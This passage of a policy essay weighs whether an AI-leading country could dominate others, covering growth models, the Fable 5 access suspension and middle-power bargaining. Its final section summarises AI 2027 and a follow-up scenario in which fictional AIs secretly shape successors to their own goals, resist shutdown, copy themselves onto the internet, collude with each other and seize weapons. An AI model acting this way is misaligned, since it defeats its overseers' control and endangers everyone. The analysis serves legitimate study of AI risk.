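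Neither offered evidence on how fast robots could multiply, and Kokotajlo called his own earlier forecast of the industrial build-up an "extremely unconfident best guess". Even so, a trailing country is in much less danger if it can buy AI nearly as good as the leader's than if it has to wait until it can build its own.

### Claiming the solar system

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson reasons that if technology made the rest usable, and raw materials didn't limit growth, output could rise by a factor of a billion. A country that used a temporary lead to seize the whole solar system would control more than 99.9% of all resources.

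It isn't clear that a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources. The other countries would see the attempt coming and might insist on their share. Davidson leaves open whether whoever arrives first could take nearly everything.

Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader produces 90% of world output because it has better technology. Technology may have ultimate limits, and once the leader reached them, the others would gradually catch up. But if the leader had already claimed 90% of the solar system, the others would still have only a tenth of the resources between them, even with equal technology.

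Under such a division, a country with 1% of world output would get ten million times as much solar energy as the whole Earth receives today. Its people could be vastly richer than people are today, but they could never again hope to match the leader. This is the most extreme case of a country gaining in absolute terms while losing in relative terms.

### A single company

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, which would put trailing companies out of the race early on. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. Since AI would be doing nearly all the world's cognitive labour, the company would control that labour, but it would still own very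 few factories.

Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times its yearly output of about $100 trillion. The company couldn't buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it acquired capital worth $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world combined.

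Doubling every month is a very strong assumption. Davidson himself expects physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI, and at that rate $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that he should have started counting from the end of the burst of software progress, when the company's AI would be much better at designing robots. This made the case more plausible to him, but he would still bet against it.

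Diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because the company's managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors catch up. But the company would have to build most of the world's industry under a government that has an army and strong reasons to intervene.

### What economists expect

Most economists expect much slower growth than this. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public about the future of the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, a little above official forecasts. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

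On average, these economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked them about the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, they still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less came from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

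If the economists are right, no country will outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the United States grew at 3.5% a year from now until 2050 and every other country grew at 2.5%, as if AI had helped only the United States. The American share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 30%.

The main reason for the economists' caution is what Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call "weak links". An economy performs many tasks, and a large amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They write total output Y as a combination of the outputs Yᵢ of all the tasks:

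Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The number σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is ½, the formula reduces to 1/Y = Σ 1/Yᵢ, so ten tasks with an output of 10 each give a total output of 1. If machines made five of those tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, total output would only double. If they did the same for nine tasks, total output would be ten times its original level, and only automating the last task would remove the limit. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

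Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data since 1950, in a draft whose numbers they say may change. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even the fastest scenario has growth of just 13% in 2040, and expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30%.

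A slow explosion wouldn't necessarily protect trailing countries. In the two-economy example, the larger economy takes 33 years to reach the point where the formula breaks down, and its share still rises to 98%. But the extra decades would give the others time to copy the leader, so the later the explosion comes, the more the leader would have to do to prevent diffusion.

### Physical output and nuclear weapons

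Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks economists mostly avoid the question of what happens if AI can do all human work. He calculates how fast the American economy could reproduce its own factories, machines and robot workers if it needed no human labour. His data are the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He estimates that physical output could double roughly every year without any new technology, or in under two years allowing for construction delays. Growth is much slower today because additional factories would have no workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

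Binder answers the weak-link argument by saying that workers can move. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers replaced by machines in the other nineteen could switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. His charge of avoidance doesn't quite fit the survey, which asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most tasks. But robots in that scenario can only "assist" in any home or factory, which is less than the full automation he assumes.

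The forecasts also measure different things. Economists forecast GDP, which counts goods and services at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. Binder does not try to convert that output into GDP, because goods that machines make in huge quantities would become very cheap. A country's GDP could grow slowly because haircuts and childcare still needed people, while its production of steel and drones, which matters more for a neighbour's security, doubled every year.

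The economy Binder describes grows fast but at a constant rate, so a given head start puts the leader ahead by a fixed multiple. A two-year head start would give it four times the production of a rival that began at the same size. Seven months, the average lag of Chinese models, would give it about one and a half times. These figures assume the factories already exist, and Binder expects the first doublings to be much slower. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double.

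A country with a strong industrial base might use those years to overtake the leader in AI. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. China's lead in electricity generation makes this a serious possibility.

A huge economy also might not be enough for domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A leader that had outgrown the world might later use its industry to defeat a nuclear deterrent, but it would then need the same superior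 weapons as a leader that set out to win by force. Countries without nuclear weapons lack this protection, and most of them could lose their independence just by being outgrown.

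## The view that trailing countries will depend on the leader's AI

A country could lose much of its independence even without explosive economic growth or a war, if its banks, hospitals and army came to depend on AI that foreigners could switch off. This milder view assumes that AI becomes a basic input to most kinds of work, as electricity is now, and that a few firms under one or two governments supply the best AI, with no close substitutes. The firms could then charge high prices, and their governments could demand concessions from customers and cut off those who refused.

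Countries that import oil already live with a similar dependence, but they can store months of oil and buy it from many sellers. Nobody can stockpile the future answers of a model in someone else's data centre. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples of companies withholding similar services. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service there. Nearly four years later, the American company Planet Labs withheld its satellite pictures of the war in Iran at the White House's request.

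### Why access might shrink

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, predicts in his May 2026 essay *Cut Off* that access to the best AI models will become scarce and selective. Many people outside Silicon Valley instead expect AI to become so abundant that countries will compete only on how well they use it. Leicht gives three reasons for his prediction.

The first is security. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so its developer may let trusted defenders use it first. Developers also want to prevent distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Leicht thinks distillation partly explains why companies such as DeepSeek have stayed only six to nine months behind. A developer can't easily earn back its research costs if a copy appears after half a year, so Leicht expects developers to vet their customers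 more strictly.

Computing power is another constraint. Microsoft could sell its software to one more country at almost no extra cost, but an AI company needs more chips to serve more users. Cheaper computing doesn't remove this constraint, because when this year's best model becomes cheap next year, the best model will be a different and more expensive one. A country therefore gets less bargaining power from being a large market than it did with ordinary software.

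Finally, American officials who control access for security reasons could also use that control for other purposes. Leicht points out that the Trump administration tends to bundle its demands, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence when trade talks stall.

Together, these pressures mean that American security agencies get a new model first, followed by trusted American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones. Most other customers get it months later, often only through a limited product such as a chatbot, and by then the agencies already have the next one.

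In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht notes that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model, and he worries that a permanent lag of this length would compound. But a constant delay does not compound by itself. A country two months behind on the same growth path produces about 0.5% less than it would without the delay if output grows by 3% a year, and about 11% less if output doubles every year. The gap widens only if the leader uses its head start to gain something lasting, such as customers who never return to the trailing country's firms.

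Leicht's argument is stronger for work in which one side's AI competes directly against the other's, such as hacking or financial trading, because no fixed level of quality is good enough. A bank needs defences that match this month's attacks, while a clinic that uses AI to read X-rays has no opponent and can do well with last year's model. Late access would therefore mostly harm defence, finance and fiercely competitive industries.

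Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier AI developer. He fears they will face the risks of AI without getting the benefits, because criminals can use AI to attack them and foreign competitors can use it to undercut their exports, even if these countries have no access to it. He expects them to keep growing, but more slowly than the countries at the frontier, and to steadily lose influence.

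Leicht thinks a middle power is most likely to end up in this position by trying to be self-sufficient. Its government keeps out American AI to protect a national champion. Local firms then have to work with worse AI, so they can no longer compete abroad, and the government has to protect them too. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with. Leicht doubts that today's ageing middle powers could do that. His argument depends on the protected AI being much worse than American AI. If it were only slightly worse, protection would cost a few percent, and independence might be worth that.

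### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The first organisations selected included no company or government outside the United States, according to Leicht. When Anthropic wanted to add more, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. OpenAI also limited the release of its own cybersecurity model.

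Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil of Carnegie recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks after that announcement, the American government told Anthropic to cut off all foreigners.

The restricted release shows that American allies may have to wait for a model that matters to their security, and that Washington can influence how long they wait. It is weak evidence that anyone meant to pressure them, because Anthropic had a plausible reason for caution and most American companies did not get access either.

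The head start may have helped some of the countries that had to wait. American firms reportedly used it to make themselves more resilient, and fixing a widely used program also protects its foreign users. However, Leicht cites early media reports that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, may already have been using Mythos for attacks. A country without access would have been less able to find the same weaknesses in its own systems before they were exploited.

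### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The second case involved a public product, Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has safeguards that block uses such as hacking. Anthropic released it in the second week of June 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

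The Commerce Department issued the order as an export control directive. The United States had applied export controls to the chips and tools behind AI for years, but National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. American export law can treat access by a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

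Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so a foreign customer who lost Fable 5 couldn't count on getting the best model from Anthropic's main American competitor. The government later dropped that restriction too.

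Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow one, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The order may also have been partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had ties to China. Tom Reed cited a Wired report of this in a June interview with Leicht for the podcast 80,000 Hours.

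The order made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan or Italy (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*, 2026). The European Commission's spokesperson said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Canada's prime minister warned against relying on a few powerful American companies. G7 leaders met in France within days, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. The meeting produced nothing binding, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

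The suspension shows that the American government can take a leading model away from every foreign customer within hours, without warning its allies. But this wasn't coercion, because the government didn't ask any ally for a concession. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks American officials hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage" of domestic policy. He finds this worse than coercion in one way, because a country can't negotiate its way out of a dispute that isn't about it.

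The case also doesn't show how much a long cut-off would hurt. Fable 5 had been on the market for only a few days, so few hospitals or ministries can have depended on it. Countries would find it much harder to cope with an order that covered all of Anthropic's models after years of use.

The precedent is more worrying for trailing countries than its outcome suggests, because the order applied only to foreigners. Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. The threat of further orders encourages AI companies to learn to verify nationality. If they do, the next suspension could deprive foreign firms of a model that their American competitors still have. The government would also face fewer complaints at home, so it would have less reason to end the suspension quickly.

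### Four scenarios from Carnegie

According to Winter-Levy and his co-authors, whether such a cut-off would be a nuisance or a disaster depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", their name for the gap in quality between the best models and cheap substitutes, such as open-source ones. These two variables produce four possible scenarios.

Leicht's fears apply to **Chokepoint World**, where progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group builds advanced AI that others can't easily copy. The developers keep improving it with large amounts of computing power, block distillation and protect their secrets, while American export controls preserve the lead in chips. Washington then has both a reason and the ability to restrict the best systems. Allied governments may get special access, but the public won't.

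Judging by their names, the other worlds combine slow progress with a large gap (**Tiered Access**), fast progress with a small gap (**Transform or Die**), and slow progress with a small gap (**Adopt for Advantage**). If the gap is large but progress is slow, a country still needs permission to use the best models, but it has years to negotiate or build alternatives. If the gap is small, a threat to withhold the best model is weak, because the country can use a cheap one that is nearly as good. With fast progress, that country would still have to reorganise its economy quickly, but it wouldn't depend on one supplier for the tools.

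The view that trailing countries will become dependent therefore rests more on the size of the gap than on the speed of progress, but the two are probably related. According to the Carnegie paper, if progress comes mainly from spending more on computing power, it may be both fast and concentrated in the leading country. That would make the most dangerous combination, fast progress and a large gap, more likely than if the two were unrelated.

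A Carnegie paper recommends that middle powers look for a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, because it would be useful in almost every scenario and most useful where AI threatens them most. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also lists specialising in one part of the supply chain among its four strategies. Such a position takes a long time to build. The Carnegie paper's example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and now profits from them. A country that started today might not have anything indispensable to sell before the next few generations of AI arrived.

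### Who gets the income

Depending on the leader's AI would not necessarily make a country poor. Electricity companies earn only a small part of the income that electricity makes possible, and most of the rest goes to the people and firms who use it. Davidson, writing for Forethought, suggests that AI could work the same way, and that most of the gains could go to countries other than the United States if two conditions hold.

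One condition is that AI companies keep only a small part of the gains. They might have to, because several sell similar products and would undercut each other. The people who supply the factories, skills and brands that AI needs would also demand their share. The other condition is that most of these inputs, and most of the customers, stay outside the leader's borders.

In symbols, suppose that AI companies keep a share s of all the income AI creates, and that a fraction f of the remainder arises outside the leader's country. If the leader's citizens own all the AI companies, the rest of the world gets:

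Share of the rest of the world = (1 − s) × f

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so 0.75 is a natural starting value for f. The other numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Share kept by AI companies (s) | Fraction of the remainder outside the leader (f) | Share of the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% |
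| 0.7 | 0.25 | 7.5% |

If either condition fails, the rest of the world's share falls from more than half to about a fifth. If foreigners owned a fifth of the AI companies, their dividends would offset part of this loss, raising the share in the second row from 22.5% to 36.5%.

Leicht's argument about scarce computing power casts doubt on the first condition. Companies undercut each other when they have spare capacity, but they have no need to lower prices if they can all sell everything their chips produce. The second condition may not last either. Once AI and robots can do the work of a German toolmaker, a factory no longer has to be near German toolmakers. Leicht hopes that the industrial skills of Germany, Italy and Japan, or India's biotech production, will remain bottlenecks, but he expects no such advantage to be permanent.

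Even if both conditions held, a country's income wouldn't protect it from pressure, because a country that earned a great deal by using foreign AI would lose much of that income if the supplier withdrew it. Competition among American companies can keep prices low, but it can't prevent a cut-off if the US government can order all of them to stop supplying the country.

Poor countries have fewer factories and skilled workers to combine with AI, so f is likely to be low for them as a group. In January 2026, White House economists asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI might cause countries' incomes to diverge, as the Industrial Revolution did. Most economies had grown at similar, slow rates for centuries, until the industrialising ones accelerated and left the others behind.

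The economists review other people's estimates of AI's effect on growth and jobs. They consider AI's future impact uncertain, so they concentrate on what they can measure now, and compare countries by investment in AI, model performance, and how widely people use AI. They find clear leaders, and note that many of these measures double every few months. But investment and model performance show where companies build AI more than who gains from it. A country could attract little investment and train no models, yet still benefit greatly by using AI well, so adoption is the most relevant measure for a poor country.

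The paper is also political and ends with a review of what President Trump is doing to keep America ahead. The United Nations' technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, uses the same historical comparison as a warning. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* reports that he fears a "Second Great Divergence" if countries try to develop AI alone.

A modest difference in growth could be enough for this. If AI added one percentage point a year to growth in some countries and nothing in others, incomes that started out equal would differ by 28% after 25 years and by a factor of 2.7 after a century. The poorer countries would suffer a serious loss of relative income, but they would have decades to adopt the technology.

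### Bargaining for access

Davidson has a two-stage plan for how middle powers could use America's need for allies against China. The first stage is to keep as much economic and military leverage as possible, above all by securing frontier access. He wants them to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and on comparable access for their armed forces. He suggests several ways to get this:

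- They can host data centres in return for guaranteed access.
- They can use so much American AI that AI companies would lose a lot of money by cutting them off.
- Once AI companies are on the stock market, governments can invest in them in return for guarantees.
- They can support American foreign policy, which gives Washington a reason to keep them strong.
- They can build a relationship with China, and threaten to send it their chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States refuses them access.
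- Much later, they can demand "kill switches", so that they could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew its AI.

Davidson knows that the last two are far outside what governments now consider. The second stage of his plan is a back-up, in which the United States builds its superintelligence to refuse to crush other countries. He thinks success at either stage would be enough, but wants middle powers to push for both from the start.

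Leicht also favours trading data centres for access. Under such a deal, a country would offer cheap electricity and fast construction, and an AI company would promise in writing to sell that country whatever it sells to American businesses. If the company broke its promise, the country could cut the power, leaving the company with expensive chips it couldn't use. If the US government ordered the company to cut off access, the company would therefore have a reason to lobby for an exception. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to provide a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could probably get such a deal.

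Having a data centre gives a country more bargaining power than buying AI does. If computing power is scarce, an AI company that loses a foreign market can sell the same capacity elsewhere, so Davidson's advice to become a large customer may achieve little. A data centre adds to the scarce supply, and the company can't easily replace it.

Agreements to share AI technology have a poor record so far. The United States and Britain signed a technology agreement that included data centres, but according to Leicht, American negotiators later brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI withdrew from its part of the project. He says that no existing deal guarantees access to frontier models. Hosting foreign AI can also be dangerous. Gupta says that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, in the first publicly confirmed military attack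 on commercial AI infrastructure.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve a meaningful choice if they act together. The Hindustan Times article proposes small alliances, such as one combining Indian talent, French low-carbon electricity and Japanese hardware. If the United States restricted access to its models, such a bloc could threaten to switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or to chips designed elsewhere.

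A threat to switch works only if the alternative is good enough and the members stay together. The Americans could offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls to leave. Leicht, who discusses the same problem in the context of a joint AI project, thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would be unreliable partners because they need American security guarantees. But a bloc would get most of its strength from countries in the chip supply chain, including Japan and South Korea.

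### Leverage or vassalage

The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this approach, arguing in *Middle Power Leverage is Vassalage with Better Branding* (October 2026) that such bargains deepen the capture they are meant to limit.

If a country moves its hospitals, tax office and armed forces onto American AI, the supplier has more to lose from a cut-off, but the country's potential loss grows much faster. Suppose the country provides 3% of an AI company's sales and uses the company's AI in a third of its economy. A cut-off would cost the company 3% of its revenue for a while and could bring the country to a standstill. The American government, which would give the order, might lose almost nothing. Leicht accepts part of this downside, writing that his strategy requires "deeply entrenched technological dependence" and geopolitical submission.

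Leicht replies that refusing the bargain would be worse, since a country that shut out American AI would be poorer and weaker. Gupta doubts that any option removes dependence. A country that builds its military AI at home still needs foreign chips, models and cloud services, and if it buys from several suppliers, they may all answer to the same one or two governments.

European researchers divided along similar lines after the Fable 5 suspension. In statements collected in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint European investment modeled on Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should instead secure access by contract, backed by credible trade threats. Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* gives some support to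 his pessimism about competing, since it puts the reported valuation of Mistral, France's leading AI company, at about a fortieth of Anthropic's.

A third researcher, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, defined digital sovereignty as the ability to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict. The contracts Leicht proposes would not have secured that ability in June. They would promise a country the same access as the American market, and Leicht concedes that the suspension was "perfectly compliant" with such a promise because Americans had no access either. He sees the contracts mainly as insurance against economic favouritism. He thinks access in a security crisis would depend on a country's standing with Washington and on whether its companies met American security standards.

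## The view that leader and trailing actors lose together

Trailing actors who contract for access or ally with the future winner assume that the leader will still control its AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the leader won't. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Developers train an AI by rewarding what it does and can't choose its goals directly, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to end up with goals that nobody intended. It could pursue almost any goal better if it had the planet's energy and materials and no people could interfere.

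If this view is right, a country's position in the race has no effect on whether its people survive. Everyone in the United States, China and Peru would die, and a faster leader would only make that happen sooner. But the view assumes that alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, is extremely hard. Experts disagree about how hard it is.

### The Manhattan Trap

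One can think a race is self-defeating without being this pessimistic. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take no position on how likely loss of control is. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, and argue that these beliefs imply the race is too dangerous to enter.

Advocates of racing have to believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also have to believe that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Otherwise there would be little to gain from being first, or nobody to race against. The advantage must also arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual build-up. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these beliefs:

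- **War.** As in the model of Amadori and his co-authors, a rival that expects to lose has a reason to attack first. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, since the project would need enormous data centres. China might hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.
- **Loss of control.** An AI that can defeat every other army can also defeat the army of the country that built it. A sudden jump in ability would also leave little time for safety work, and competition would draw researchers away from it.
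- **Concentration of power.** The few people in command of the AI would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as the United States had over China. A race to protect liberal democracy could therefore end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The state should hold back if:

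10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9

With these numbers, a state that is only 12% confident that its rival will hold back should still hold back itself, so even a treaty with poor inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman therefore see little need for the kind of enforcement Yudkowsky proposed in TIME in 2023, which included being willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Others have since made similar proposals, including the "verified slowdown" between the United States and China in Axios' *First look* (2026).

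### If alignment is easy

The argument about control is the weakest part of the paper for someone who thinks alignment is easy. Katzke and Futerman show that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence arrives suddenly in a race, but not that it is likely. An optimist might accept the risk even if it rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

They themselves give an example in which racing makes sense. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. A state that considers subjugation as bad as extinction should take the 10% risk. Its citizens might disagree. Holding back is better if China would keep control of its AI and living under Chinese domination is less than half as bad as everyone dying. The physicist Arthur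 Compton took an extreme version of this position when discussing the fear that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. He said accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind.

The example leaves out war and a seizure of power at home. Suppose each also has a 10% chance of ruining the project. The chance of at least one of the three disasters is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and racing looks worse than holding back, which carries a 20% risk. If alignment is so easy that loss of control has only a 1% chance, the total is still about 20%, the same as for holding back. But an optimist who puts war and a seizure of power at 5% each gets about 11% and should race. The percentages for war and a seizure of power are invented, and treating all these disasters as equally bad is crude. Still, the calculation shows that an optimist about alignment can't dismiss the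 paper without also thinking the other two dangers are fairly unlikely.

Easy alignment may even make those dangers worse. China has more to fear from an American superintelligence that reliably follows American orders than from one that might malfunction. And an AI that obeys whoever is in charge would also obey the leader of a coup, whereas human soldiers might refuse.

The bigger weakness is the payoff for racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman can set as low as 2 because they assume that states want security rather than supremacy. If alignment is easy and the leader would enjoy dominating the world, the payoff might be 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint. Racing is then worth 12p + (1 − p), which exceeds the 10p from restraint for every value of p, so no amount of trust would persuade the leader to hold back. For someone who expects alignment to be easy, the conclusion that both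 sides should prefer restraint holds only if the leader doesn't much want to dominate, or if an attempt to dominate would probably end in war or a coup.

### The two endings of AI 2027

Two scenarios by professional forecasters show how these dangers might combine, though neither is evidence that they will. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research in 2027, while its Chinese rival DeepCent steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays a few months behind. That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. DeepCent is two months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if OpenBrain pauses. A committee of managers and officials must decide what to do, and the story splits into two endings.

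In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. China's leader fears both American power and misaligned AI. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the American president sees no reason to stop while he is winning. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. China's AI is misaligned too, and both AIs urge their governments to build robot armies. The two countries then make peace by handing their chips to a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but serves the AIs that designed it. In 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons.

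In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, so it loses its lead for a while. But the government closes the AGI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The managers of those companies get a place in the merged project. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that follows its overseers' orders.

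| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Becomes very rich, loses control without noticing, and dies out | Dominates the world, with 10 to 20 executives and officials in control of the AI |
| **China** | Fails to get a pause, loses control of its own AI, and dies out | Its AI betrays it, and a bloodless coup around 2030 leads to elections |
| **Other countries** | Call for a pause in vain, share in the boom, and die out | Escape poverty, and join a world government that the United States controls |

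The leader and trailing actors lose together only in the race ending. The slowdown ending is closer to the dominance camp's forecast, since most countries lose their sovereignty while their people become much better off. The United States is ahead in both endings at the time of the vote, but in the race ending it loses anyway because it uses its lead to deploy an AI it has reason to distrust.

Readers shouldn't take the two endings as equally likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the dates are roughly their most likely case, that their median forecast for AGI is somewhat later, and that they hope none of it comes true. They also found the happier ending harder to write, because it had to get from a bad situation to a good outcome.

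### Several nearly equal projects

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has no close American competitor. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the organisation Kokotajlo works with, gives it two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both only a month behind. The other main change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

Several projects produce different kinds of AI. Elara-3, the model from Elaris, is honest and mostly does what its developers intend. The government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, gets ambiguous results, and decides to shut down Agent-4. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied itself with China's leading AI, Deep-2. Agent-4 later publishes itself on the internet and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It warns them that the United States wants to make their countries permanent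 client states, and offers to work for them in their own data centres, where they could switch it off.

Washington makes a rival offer, setting aside 15% of US AI compute for foreign governments that accept inspections and giving its closest allies limited votes on how the United States develops AI. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, turn this down because they would still depend on the United States. They start using Agent-4 instead. In trying to escape the dependence that Leicht and others worry about, they come to rely on an AI that is using them to gain power.

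The crisis peaks when Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further American progress. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have gained control of many conventional weapons and some biological ones, but they had estimated only a 10% chance of taking over the world. Elara-3 also has far more computing power and will soon outgrow them. So the AIs make a deal among themselves. Elara-3 gets Earth and a quarter of the resources in space on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets half of the space resources, and Agent-4 the remaining quarter.

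Three quarters of space is a very large concession to make to avoid a war that the other side would probably lose. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can demand it because they will become irrelevant if they do nothing, so they are willing to risk war. Elara-3 wants to prevent deaths and, like the people it represents, prefers a small certain share to a risk of losing everything. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the obedient AI is clearly stronger than its rival and gets most of space for people. Here the obedient AI has only a narrow lead, so people get much less.

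Until the new chips that enforce the treaty are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute, which damages the economy, and accept intrusive surveillance. After that, people get a basic income, rapid scientific progress and a quarter of space. The governments of China and other authoritarian countries fall because Deep-2 and Agent-4 have betrayed them. Trailing countries again end up in a world government led by the United States.

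In this scenario, near-equality makes companies race harder and sell powerful AI sooner, but it also lets the public see the danger earlier and makes it more likely that one of several projects gets alignment right. Kokotajlo commented that the events seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, and that a world war was also possible. The scenario's author, named only as Steven, is more hopeful about alignment than the rest of the team. He thought the treaty could plausibly break down, and chose the version in which it holds partly because that was easier to model.

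### Evidence from 2026

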